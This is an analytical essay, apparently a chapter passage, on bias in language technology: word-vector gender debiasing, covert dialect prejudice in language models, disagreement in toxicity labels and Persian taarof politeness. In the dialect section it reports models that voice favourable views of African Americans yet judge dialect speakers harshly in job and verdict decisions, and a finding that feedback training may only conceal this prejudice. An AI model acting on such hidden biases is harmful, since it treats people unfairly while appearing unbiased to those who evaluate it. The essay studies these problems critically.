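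Schmidt (2016), in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, made a similar objection. Schmidt, who writes as a cultural historian and had already tried removing gender from word vectors, pointed out that a set of vectors is only a compressed table of which words occur together, so it cannot prove a theory of meaning. He also thought the draft's standard for engineers was too low. In his view, nobody needs a professional ethicist to see that a job-recommendation engine should be debiased, and telling engineers to consult one first would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. He allowed that the draft might only mean that people should debias vectors when they use them, and not before distributing them, but he expected that in most cases no one would then do it.

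In *Should we let someone use AI to delete human bias?* (2016), Bryson asked whether technology companies should be setting new norms for language, and whether the law would regulate them. This is a fair question, but it also applies to leaving the vectors unaltered. A company that does so spreads the norms of whoever wrote the training text, and nobody chose those writers to set norms either.

### Deleting the gender direction

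Bryson and Schmidt were arguing about a method from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). The method relies on the fact that subtracting one word vector from another often isolates a relationship between the words. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can solve analogies by arithmetic. In vectors from Google News, the difference between "man" and "woman" was also roughly the same as the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

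Bolukbasi and colleagues first find a gender direction. They take ten pairs such as "she" and "he", subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and compute the single direction $g$ that best captures these differences. They then neutralise every word that should have no gender. If $\vec w$ is the word's vector, $\vec w\cdot g$ measures how far it leans along the gender direction. The method subtracts that part and stretches the remainder back to length one:

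$$\vec w_{\text{new}}=\frac{\vec w-(\vec w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert \vec w-(\vec w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

A further step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that this also removes useful distinctions, such as the fact that "grandfather", but not "grandmother", can be a verb meaning to exempt existing cases from a new rule. They offer a softer version for applications where such distinctions matter.

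The team also had to decide which words should keep their gender. They picked 218 by hand with the help of dictionary definitions, then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases. They admit that the choice is partly subjective. One of their difficult cases is "rabbi", since Reform Jewish congregations recognise female rabbis, so whether the word is male by definition depends on the congregation. Although the deletion is mathematically exact, it depends on a judgement about whose usage counts.

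To test the method, Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate 150 analogies to "she" and "he", and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each one. A majority considered 19% of the analogies from the original vectors stereotypical, compared with 6% from the altered vectors. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the altered ones with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of vector quality hardly changed. The researchers accepted that the original associations might be useful statistics in special cases, but recommended that developers "err on the side of neutrality" because they were concerned that systems using the vectors could amplify bias. For example, a search engine using the original vectors might rank John's page above Mary's for a query about computer science students, even if the pages were otherwise identical, making women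 in the field harder to find.

A small invented example suggests another explanation for the unchanged scores, which seem to be evidence against the claim that debiasing necessarily harms meaning. In the example, vectors have only three coordinates and the gender direction is $(1,0,0)$, so a word with a positive first coordinate leans male.

| Word | Before | After neutralising |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
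| receptionist | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| engineer | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |
| programmer | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0, 1) |

For "nurse", the lean is −0.6. Subtracting it leaves $(0, 0.8, 0)$, and dividing by the length, 0.8, gives $(0,1,0)$. All four words now have a gender component of zero, but the two clusters are still there. The cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" has risen from 0.96 to 1, while the cosine between "nurse" and "engineer" has only risen from −0.36 to 0. Anyone who knows that "nurse" used to lean female can therefore guess that "receptionist" did too.

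Bolukbasi and colleagues were aware of indirect associations like this, and proposed a measure of how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender. It compares their similarity before and after the gender component goes:

$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{\vec w\cdot\vec v-\dfrac{\vec w_\perp\cdot\vec v_\perp}{\lVert \vec w_\perp\rVert\,\lVert \vec v_\perp\rVert}}{\vec w\cdot\vec v}$$

Here $\vec w_\perp$ is the part of $\vec w$ that remains after the subtraction. In the paper's vectors, the measure attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. In the invented example, it gives $(0.96-1)/0.96$, or about −4%, for "nurse" and "receptionist", which would mean that gender contributes nothing to their similarity. That is correct if the second coordinate records something like dealing with the public, but wrong if it records that people think of both as women's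 jobs. The measure gives the same result in either case because it counts only what lies along the gender direction as gender.

Real vectors behaved much like the invented ones. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that leaned most strongly male before the deletion and the 500 that leaned most strongly female, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without any information about gender. With the original vectors, the clusters matched the words' gender leanings 99.9% of the time. After Bolukbasi and colleagues' deletion, they still matched 92.5% of the time. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the debiased vectors, labelled with each word's original gender leaning, and it predicted the original leanings of 4,000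 other words with 88.88% accuracy. A rival method, which builds gender-neutral vectors from the start, did no better on the classifier test.

Some of the gender associations that survived are not stereotypes. "Breastfeeding" and "bra" were among the words that had leaned most strongly female, and good vectors should reflect their connection to women. Gonen and Goldberg also chose extreme words, so the percentages would presumably be lower for ordinary vocabulary. But their practical warning still applies. A program that learns from past hiring decisions to prefer men can use the cluster instead of the pronoun, even though its vectors have passed the official test.

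The quality scores stayed level partly because the method removed so little of the gender association, so they don't show that developers could remove the rest without lowering quality. Caliskan and colleagues were right that prejudice could return through proxies, but their stronger claim that removal must damage meaning remained untested.

### Models that reject stereotypes and act on them

A modern language model computes a new vector for each word in each sentence, so it has no fixed list that a developer could edit once. Developers mostly use preference training to change the model's answers instead. Models trained this way generally do well when asked directly about stereotypes, but *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) showed that they could still produce stereotyped associations and decisions. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes a test for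 such associations, in which the model chooses which of two names, such as John and Sara, goes with words like "professional", "baby" and "kitchen".

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that more parameters and more training data reduced explicit stereotypes in models' output, while indirect ones tended to get stronger. Preference training and similar methods suppressed explicit stereotypes but had little effect on indirect ones. Lin and Li (2025) surveyed the field in *Implicit Bias in LLMs* and found little research on reducing indirect stereotypes.

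In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a technique from linguistics in which listeners judge a speaker from recordings in different dialects. Without mentioning race, they gave language models tweets in African American English, such as one that began "I be so happy when I wake up", and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. The models had to complete a sentence like "A person who says this tends to be", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to various adjectives after each version.

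When GPT-4 was asked openly about African Americans, its top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant", but its top adjectives for speakers of the dialect included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Across the models tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the adjectives for the dialect were on average less favourable than those in any survey of American stereotypes since 1933. Further experiments indicated that a general bias against dialects, or against departures from standard English, could not fully explain the result.

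Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% and 22.8% of the time, respectively. These figures combine matched pairs with unrelated tweets, which also differ in content, but Hofmann and colleagues report consistent results across the two sets. No court would decide a case this way, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a real system would go wrong, but they show that a connotation of someone's grammar can change a verdict.

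To see what human feedback contributes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. They conclude that feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. The results also fit a less dramatic explanation, that the training changed only the answers to the kind of question people thought to ask. Either way, a developer who tested only questions that openly asked about African Americans would have thought the problem solved. The study later appeared in *Nature* as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

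More recent work looks for causes of the prejudice and conditions that make it worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews evidence from the whole training process. Quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English before pretraining, so it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major collections. Reward models also tend to score it lower, so preference training may contribute to the prejudice as well as failing to remove it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate equivalent tweets one at a time and then in pairs. The models showed more prejudice when rating pairs. Employers usually compare applicants with one another, so a safety test that scores applicants one at a time could understate the problem.

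### Consequences for the separation view

Supporters of the separation view predicted that deleting associations would leave proxies behind, and the clusters and the dialect results both support this prediction. But they also hoped that a system could hold an association without acting on it. In their 2016 draft, Caliskan and colleagues based that hope on human behavior, citing a laboratory study in which scores on the Implicit Association Test did not predict how cooperatively people behaved. The evidence from language models is less encouraging, since their associations do show up in their choices about jobs and verdicts.

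Better understanding does not seem to be enough to remove bias either. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at processing African American English but also more prejudiced against its speakers. This counts against an optimistic idea in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023). On its theory of meaning, a model that has learned from a society's language already grasps that society's concepts of race, gender and morality, so current alignment methods are limited at best and may be counterproductive. Such a model may grasp these concepts in some sense, but it could still treat people badly because of their race.

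The rule in Bryson's keyboard works because a programmer can list the forbidden words. She proposed similar explicit rules for language systems, which would change "his" to "their" in "the typical programmer likes to tie his tie". Such a rule can't catch bias in a decision to rank one applicant below another, because the decision contains no word to look for.

It would be premature to call the separation view refuted. Its supporters wanted a separate component with rules that people could inspect. Preference training instead adjusts the same network that holds the associations, and its effects on questions outside the training data are hard to predict.

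Some evidence also suggests that awareness helps when something triggers it. Sun and colleagues, whose aligned Llama 3 model nearly always paired "black" with the bad item, found that such pairings fell to 38.5%, which is below chance, when the prompts included racial names. In *Could you be wrong*, ChatGPT produced stereotyped pairings and then pointed out the stereotype when asked that question. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models reason before they answer also helps, but only in some cases. Each of these corrections depends on the knowledge that Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to delete. But someone has to supply the trigger, and a recruiter who doesn't suspect that dialect is affecting a ranking has no reason to ask about it.

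Developers could instead test decisions directly by changing an application's dialect but not its meaning, then checking that the ranking stays the same. They could also have software rewrite every application in standard English before the model ranks it, while leaving dialect alone in translation or conversation. This would remove dialect from only one decision, much like debiasing vectors at the point of use, which Schmidt thought the 2016 draft might be recommending. Rewriting would probably help only in part. Huang and colleagues' medical models still made skewed decisions after stigmatising notes were rewritten in neutral language. People who speak different dialects also tend to write about different things, and those topics would remain after rewriting, just as the cluster around "nurse" remained after gender was deleted.

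## Offensive language: whose reading becomes the label

Word vectors pick up associations from unlabeled text, but classifiers that detect abusive posts on social networks learn from labels. A company or research group pays several people, called raters or annotators, to mark each post as offensive or not, usually merges their answers by majority vote, and trains a classifier to predict the result. When raters disagree about a post, a classifier trained on the majority vote learns only the majority's reading.

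### One word from post to classifier

"Queer" was once a term of contempt, but many of the people it targeted now use it for themselves with pride. Linguists call this reclamation. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, collected tweets in which people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles used such words without apparent hostility. They picked tweets that Detoxify, a popular classifier, had rated highly toxic. One read "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker".

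A classifier could learn to do this from majority labels. Suppose ten people label the tweet. Eight are not queer, know the word mainly as an insult and mark the tweet as offensive. The other two are queer and see nothing wrong with it. The majority label is "offensive", and many datasets keep only that label. Let $q$ be the probability that the classifier gives to "offensive". Training reduces a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which for this label is $-\log q$. The penalty reaches zero only at $q=1$, so training pushes $q$ toward 1 even though the raters disagreed. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not help, because a vote of 800 to 200 produces the same label.

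Testing will not reveal the problem if the test labels come from the same kind of vote. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity task on which performance looked nearly perfect, at 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It fell to 0.73 when the test properly accounted for raters outside the majority.

Dorn and colleagues asked insiders instead. They turned 109 tweets into templates, inserted eight slurs in turn, and had six gender-queer raters judge whether the results were harmful. The raters considered 15.5% harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and 82.4% if the author did not. Some of this gap comes from the instructions, under which several acts, such as using a slur pejoratively, were harmful only when an outsider did them. The figures are still a problem for the removal view, because deleting the link between "queer" and hostility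 from a classifier would stop it from flagging the tweet about the coworker but would also let through outsiders' abuse.

The five systems that Dorn and colleagues tested mostly reacted to the word. Raters considered at most 40% of the insiders' posts that any system flagged to be harmful. Telling the three language models that the author was an insider helped only a little, and adding worked examples with reasons helped two of them rather more. These models were GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries, so current ones may well do better, but a platform often can't tell them whether the author is an insider because short posts rarely reveal who wrote them. A system that publicly identified authors as trans could also put them in danger.

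### Dialect in toxicity labels

Sap, Card and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that toxicity labels penalised African American English. In that dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" means much the same as "I saw him yesterday", but Jigsaw's Perspective tool gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

Sap and colleagues traced the pattern to the labels. In two widely used collections of tweets, the more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely raters were to mark it offensive or abusive. The team then trained a classifier on one of the collections, which had about 25,000 tweets. Among tweets that raters had not considered offensive, the classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher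 on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the bias. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in all five collections they examined.

These comparisons assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, which Sap and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. Their experiment with raters doesn't need this assumption, because it showed people the same tweets in African American English with different instructions. Raters given no information about dialect said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of answers. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when raters were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the raters were white, and some may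 have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, a sentence of context changed many labels, which suggests that the original raters had been judging the tweets by a convention the writers were not following.

### When insiders disagree

One remedy is to let members of a community label posts that use its words. This works for clear cases. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, asked members of the relevant groups about its examples of reclaimed slurs, and they accepted every one as realistic.

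Posts from real timelines are harder to label. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 raters from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge 300 posts containing slurs that their own groups have reclaimed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance, and 0.8 is usually considered high. Alpha was no higher than 0.33 on any question, and it was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether a moderation system should report the post if an insider wrote it. Some disagreement came from missing context. For example, two raters gave opposite labels to a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

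Dorn and colleagues, by contrast, found high agreement among their raters, but they had supplied an eleven-clause definition of harm and removed 88 items on which raters gave opposite answers. Chance and colleagues gave no training and asked what people wanted a moderation system to do. Researchers' instructions can produce a good deal of agreement, so neither result shows a community's natural level of consensus. Chance and colleagues also recruited through networks of AI researchers, so their figures cannot show how common each reading is among Black or queer people generally. They do show that insiders often read the same language differently, much as the women in Melbourne differed over comments on their weight.

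Perspective's scores didn't match raters' judgments well under any assumption about the author, but they came closer under some than others. For posts containing the n-word, the scores differed from the share of raters who wanted the post reported by an average of 0.42 when raters assumed the author was Black, and by only 0.14 when they assumed the author was not. In effect, the tool scored Black users' posts as if someone who wasn't Black had written them.

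### DICES: a hundred raters for every conversation

Each item typically gets only three to five raters, too few to distinguish a stable difference between groups from chance variation in who was working that day. If 40% of a population considers a chatbot's reply unsafe, the majority of a random panel of five will rate it unsafe about 32% of the time.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), dealt with this by collecting far more ratings. Raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. In the more balanced of the dataset's two parts, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers recruited them to cover all twelve combinations of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, and later removed 19 for poor work. The remaining 104 had answered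 16 questions about each conversation, covering topics such as dangerous advice, incitement to hatred and misinformation, and a single "yes" made that person's overall verdict "unsafe".

Aroyo and colleagues found high disagreement among raters, and some groups agreed among themselves more than others did. On a measure that corrects for chance, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. White raters were the most likely to converge on one answer, and multiracial raters the least. The article measures agreement within groups, not differences between them, so it supports only the conclusion that a panel's make-up affects how much its members appear to agree. The scoring rule also combines different complaints, because it counts a chatbot as unsafe whether it promotes a brand or incites hatred.

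Google's own safety experts also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse. Experts who write the rating guidelines presumably notice violations that others miss, but they may also object to things that most users don't mind. Either way, a developer who calls one of these labels the "gold" standard is choosing whose judgement counts.

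### Three ways of keeping the second reading

In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between people's labels, as opposed to mistakes. Researchers who want datasets and models to keep these differences call their approach perspectivism. It amounts to the modelling view applied to labels, and its supporters have developed several methods that differ in what they preserve.

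The simplest is the soft label, which replaces the majority's answer with the proportions of the vote. The tweet about the coworker gets 0.8 for "offensive" and 0.2 for "not offensive", and the penalty becomes

$$-0.8\log q-0.2\log(1-q)$$

This penalty is lowest at $q=0.8$, where it is 0.50 with natural logarithms, and it rises to 0.93 at $q=0.99$, so the classifier no longer lowers its penalty by being certain. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) defends soft labels by arguing that a majority label forces a model to express false confidence about ambiguous cases. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a variant that draws one rater's label at random on each pass through the data, which gives the same objective on average.

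A soft label preserves how many people disagreed but not who they were. If a crude joke also gets eight votes to two, but only one of the two dissenters is queer, its label is identical to the coworker tweet's, even though only the tweet divides people by whether they belong to the group the word describes. A platform that removes anything scoring above 0.5 will still remove the tweet.

A second approach predicts each rater's answer separately. One network reads the text $x$, and a small additional component for each rater $j$ estimates the label $y$ that this person would give:

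$$p^{(j)}(y\mid x)$$

For the coworker tweet, a well-trained model would produce eight high probabilities and two low ones, preserving the pattern of which raters agree with each other. A separate component for each rater becomes impractical when there are thousands of raters who have each labelled only a few posts. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that later methods therefore represent each rater as a list of numbers, much as word vectors represent words. A platform still has to make one decision from all these predictions, and averaging them gives 0.8 again.

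Jury learning, a method developed by Gordon and colleagues, requires the user to choose whose judgments count. Their model learned from 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, drawn from a pool of 17,280 people who also gave details such as their gender, race and politics. It combines numbers representing the comment, the individual rater and the rater's groups to predict how that person would score the comment. The user specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six queer jurors and six others. The program draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted scores within each one, and reports the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

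When Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, the moderators chose a much more varied group than the one that had produced the labels, with 2.9 times the share of non-white people. Their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The jurors were simulated by a model, whose estimate of an individual's score was off by an average of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model that gives everyone the same score.

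Jury learning preserves dissent and the identity of the dissenters. It also exposes the choice of whose readings count, which majority voting hides, but it doesn't determine what that choice should be. If everyone votes as the ten raters did, a jury with seven queer members keeps the coworker tweet by seven votes to five, and a jury with five removes it by the same margin. A moderator who doesn't want queer people on the site can also choose the jury's makeup.

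*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026), published in *Computational Linguistics*, compares fourteen ways to train a model to match a divided group of raters, using six datasets in English and Arabic and models of two sizes. According to *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the university of one of the researchers, two simple methods usually did best. They were soft labels and treating every rater's answer as a separate training example. More elaborate methods, which trained directly on the team's new measures of success, generally did worse. It makes sense that the two simple methods perform similarly. If the training examples don't record who gave which answer, the penalties for ten copies of the tweet, eight labelled one way and two the other, add up to ten times the soft-label penalty.

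The team also asked practising lawyers to compare models' classifications of requests for legal help, to see which automatic score agreed best with expert judgement. A score based on the overlap between the model's distribution and the raters' did well. The test used a single private dataset, so the result may not hold for slurs. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) raises a deeper problem with such scores, which measure how well a model matches the spread of human answers but not whether it makes good decisions. A model that gives the coworker tweet exactly 0.8 matches its raters perfectly, but a platform that relies on it may still delete the tweet. Matching the spread may still help minorities somewhat. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (2026), the same team found that training on varied labels made models fairer than training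 on majority votes, but only in certain configurations.

### From noise to signal to an end in itself

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, describe this work as part of a longer change in how researchers treat disagreement among labelers. Early language software did narrow jobs, such as identifying parts of speech, that seemed to have one right answer, so developers treated disagreement as noise and tried to eliminate it. As researchers turned to everyday language and hired large crowds to label it, they saw more disagreement and began to use it as a signal that could make models more robust. Now that chatbots advise people on everything and can influence their political beliefs, Xu and colleagues argue that developers should go further and preserve variation as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it reflects the plurality of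 human values.

When preserving variation doesn't improve accuracy, a developer who values it only as a signal can go back to majority votes, which are cheaper. Xu and colleagues would have the developer preserve it anyway, recruit raters as carefully as a survey recruits respondents, and publish each person's answers. Much of their case is still instrumental, since they also argue that preserving variation improves safety evaluations. It is also doubtful that variation is valuable in itself. Even if there are several basic values, it doesn't follow that every judgement people make about them deserves a place in a dataset. Xu and colleagues avoid the worst consequence by defining human label variation as *legitimate* disagreement, but their position then depends heavily on which disagreements count as legitimate.

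### Carelessness and hostility

Some raters rush, misunderstand the instructions or click the wrong button, and a model that learns these mistakes learns nothing about anyone's values. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which people who labelled the same item twice contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. Xu and colleagues define an error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, and cite a study of two preference-training datasets that attributed fewer than a quarter of the disagreements to pure error. The definition is sensible, but datasets normally don't record the reasons for labels, so researchers have to infer errors from other evidence.

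A rater's behaviour is one kind of evidence about whether a label is a mistake. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. This probably caught mostly careless people, but somebody who sincerely believes that nothing a chatbot writes can be unsafe would also label all 350 conversations "safe". Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere belief from error needs more work. Asking people twice has a similar weakness, because a person may reasonably change their answer about a reclaimed slur when the case is close.

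Other methods estimate how reliable each rater is from the labels alone. Many descend from a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which assumes that every item $i$ has one true label $z_i$. The label $y_{ij}$ that rater $j$ gives depends on this truth and on the rater's own tendencies to err, $a_j$:

$$p(y_{ij}\mid z_i,a_j)$$

The procedure looks for the true labels and error rates that together make the observed answers most probable. This works well for parts of speech. But if the two queer raters always differ from the other eight on a set of posts like the coworker tweet, the procedure will most likely rate the eight as reliable and the two as unreliable, and give the two less weight. The error correction would then discard the reading that the researchers wanted to keep.

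Asking raters to explain their labels provides better evidence. Xu and colleagues report that these explanations help researchers interpret disagreements but do not fully separate error from variation.

Hostility is a harder problem than carelessness, because a hostile rater can be attentive, consistent and sincere. Xu and Jurgens cite several studies in which political or racial attitudes correlated with toxicity labels, including labels for African American English. One rater might mark the coworker tweet as offensive because he doesn't want to hear from queer people at all, and another because she has heard the word shouted at a friend. Their labels are identical, so a soft label counts them equally, and checks on speed or consistency won't tell the two raters apart. Knowing the raters' demographic groups helps little, since many people in any group share neither attitude.

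To exclude the first rater's judgement, researchers need to know his reasons and have a moral standard for judging them. Schuster and Kilov's test for reasonable disagreement would work, since contempt for a minority fails it, but applying such a test means overruling some of the raters. Keeping every label only postpones that kind of decision until the platform has to act on a post, though perspectivists sometimes write as if it avoided the decision altogether.

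Xu and colleagues' most useful suggestion for this stage draws on how courts work. A court has to issue one ruling, but judges who disagree can publish a dissent, which later courts may take up. A platform could similarly record each reading and the reasons for it, then decide by a stated rule instead of by majority vote. This is close to the separation view, because the system keeps even the hostile rater's reading as knowledge about how some people react but doesn't count it as a vote. Under a rule that favours insiders' readings of their own words, the coworker tweet would stay up, with the other raters' objections on file. If a reviewer later learned that the author was an outsider taunting a colleague, those objections would be grounds for reversing the decision.

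## Persian taarof: a convention that changes what words mean

Raters of the coworker tweet disagreed mostly about the attitude behind a word, but a social convention can also change what words mean. In Iran, "would you like some?" may not be an offer, and "no, thank you" may not be a refusal, because both can be part of taarof, a system of ritual politeness. People repeatedly offer and refuse things, insist on paying for one another, and play down their own gifts and achievements. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes the textbook form, in which a guest refuses food twice and accepts it on the third offer.

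*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a test of taarof for language models. In one scenario, the model plays an employee of an Iranian company, and a colleague who is eating says, "Would you like to try some of my lunch?" Llama 3 thanked him, said it would love to, and asked what he had. An automatic politeness classifier rated the reply polite, as most people in London or Chicago probably would. Under taarof, accepting at once is wrong however graciously it is worded, since the colleague may have offered only because he was eating in front of someone.

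### How a listener gets from words to meaning

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners understand more than a speaker's words literally mean. They assume that the speaker is cooperating by being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. When a remark seems to fall short of this, they look for a further meaning that would make sense of it. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, give the example of "the kitchen is a bit warm". It would be pointless as just a report on the temperature, so the listener takes it as a request to open a window.

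Conventions save people much of the work of inferring what a speaker means. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) distinguishes indirect requests whose form a culture already recognises from those the listener has to work out in full. An Iranian who hears the offer of lunch recognises the form, but an outsider has to reason about it and gets it wrong because they don't know that people offer food whether or not they want to share it.

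The formula for Machino and colleagues' model listener shows how much depends on that premise. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a colleague really wants to share his lunch (all the numbers here are invented). Without taarof, perhaps 90% of people who want to share make an offer, and 10% of the others do. After one offer, the probability that he means it is

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.3}{0.9\times 0.3+0.1\times 0.7}\approx 0.79$$

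Under taarof, nearly everyone offers. The offer is then equally likely either way, so the probability stays at 0.3 and the listener has learned nothing. A refusal gives the colleague a chance to repeat himself. Suppose that someone who wants to share repeats the offer 80% of the time after each refusal, while someone who is only being polite does so 40% of the time after the first refusal and 20% after the second. After three offers, the probability is

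$$\frac{0.3\times 0.8\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.4\times 0.2}\approx 0.77$$

With these numbers, the listener learns about as much from three offers under taarof as from one offer without it, even though the words have the same dictionary meanings in both cases.

Taarof helps people find out what others want, but it also lets them show modesty. A footballer who deflects praise for a winning goal shows modesty without telling anyone anything about the goal. *The Mask of Civility* (2026) recounts that the linguist Geoffrey Leech included modesty among his maxims of politeness. Communities differ in how much modesty they require. *NormGenesis* (2025), which generates dialogues for several cultures, lists accepting a compliment graciously as the American norm and deflecting it as the Korean and Chinese norm.

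### What TaarofBench found

Sadr and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios from academic descriptions of taarof, and GPT-4 produced two variants of each. Five native speakers reviewed the resulting 450 scenarios, which cover 12 topics, including gifts, invitations, payment and compliments. Each scenario has a written expectation, such as "decline at first". GPT-4 judged whether a model's reply met this expectation, and agreed with human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50.

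About 30% of the scenarios are controls, in which taarof would be out of place, so a model can't get full marks by refusing everything. In one control, an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, who should accept because declining could seem disrespectful.

The researchers tested five models from 2024 and gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, split equally among native Persian speakers, heritage speakers, and non-Iranians.

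| | Correct where taarof applies | Correct on controls |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models scored 40 to 48 percentage points below native speakers where taarof applies. The abstract gives this gap as "40-48%", which could be misread as a relative difference. The human figures are rough because each group had only 11 people. The pattern is still informative because the models performed much like non-Iranians, who tend to answer directly and are right whenever directness is appropriate.

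General measures of politeness did not detect the problem. The classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met the expectations where taarof applied. Surveys of national values would probably miss it too, since they measure what people think is important, not what they mean by "no, thank you". All the models did best on gifts. Sadr and colleagues suggest this is because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also include an initial refusal, so the training data probably contain more examples of it.

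The models seem to have learned more about taarof than their English responses showed. Translating the prompts into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score in scenes where taarof applies from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25, and the two smaller models 11 to 13. The English prompts already said the scene was in Iran, but deleting the country's name made little difference to the three larger models. The conventions they followed apparently depended much more on the prompt's language than on the stated location. This is a problem for people who ask a chatbot in English for advice about an Iranian colleague, since they probably need the help more than Persian speakers do.

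Further training improved Llama 3's handling of scenarios where taarof applies. It scored 37.2% at first, 57.6% with twelve worked examples in the prompt, 59.0% after supervised fine-tuning on good replies, and 79.5% after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of good and bad replies. After preference optimisation it also got 19 of the 27 controls right, up from 17, so it had not simply learned to refuse. However, GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also judged the test, so part of the gain may come from matching GPT-4's version of taarof.

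Training on more Persian text is no substitute for such examples. Sakhaeirad and colleagues tested small models on 81 Persian customs and superstitions, pairing a description of someone who follows each custom with one of someone who breaks it. Llama 3.1 accepted 63% of the correct behaviour and rejected 73% of the violations. A version with extra Persian training accepted 91% of the correct behaviour but rejected only 30% of the violations, so it seems to have become more likely to agree with anything that sounded Persian.

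### LaCroix's argument from language

In the lunch scenario, the model may have the goal its user would want, to be polite to the colleague, and still fail because it misunderstands what he said. The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2024) defends a broader claim in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, that "linguistic communication is a necessary condition for robust value alignment".

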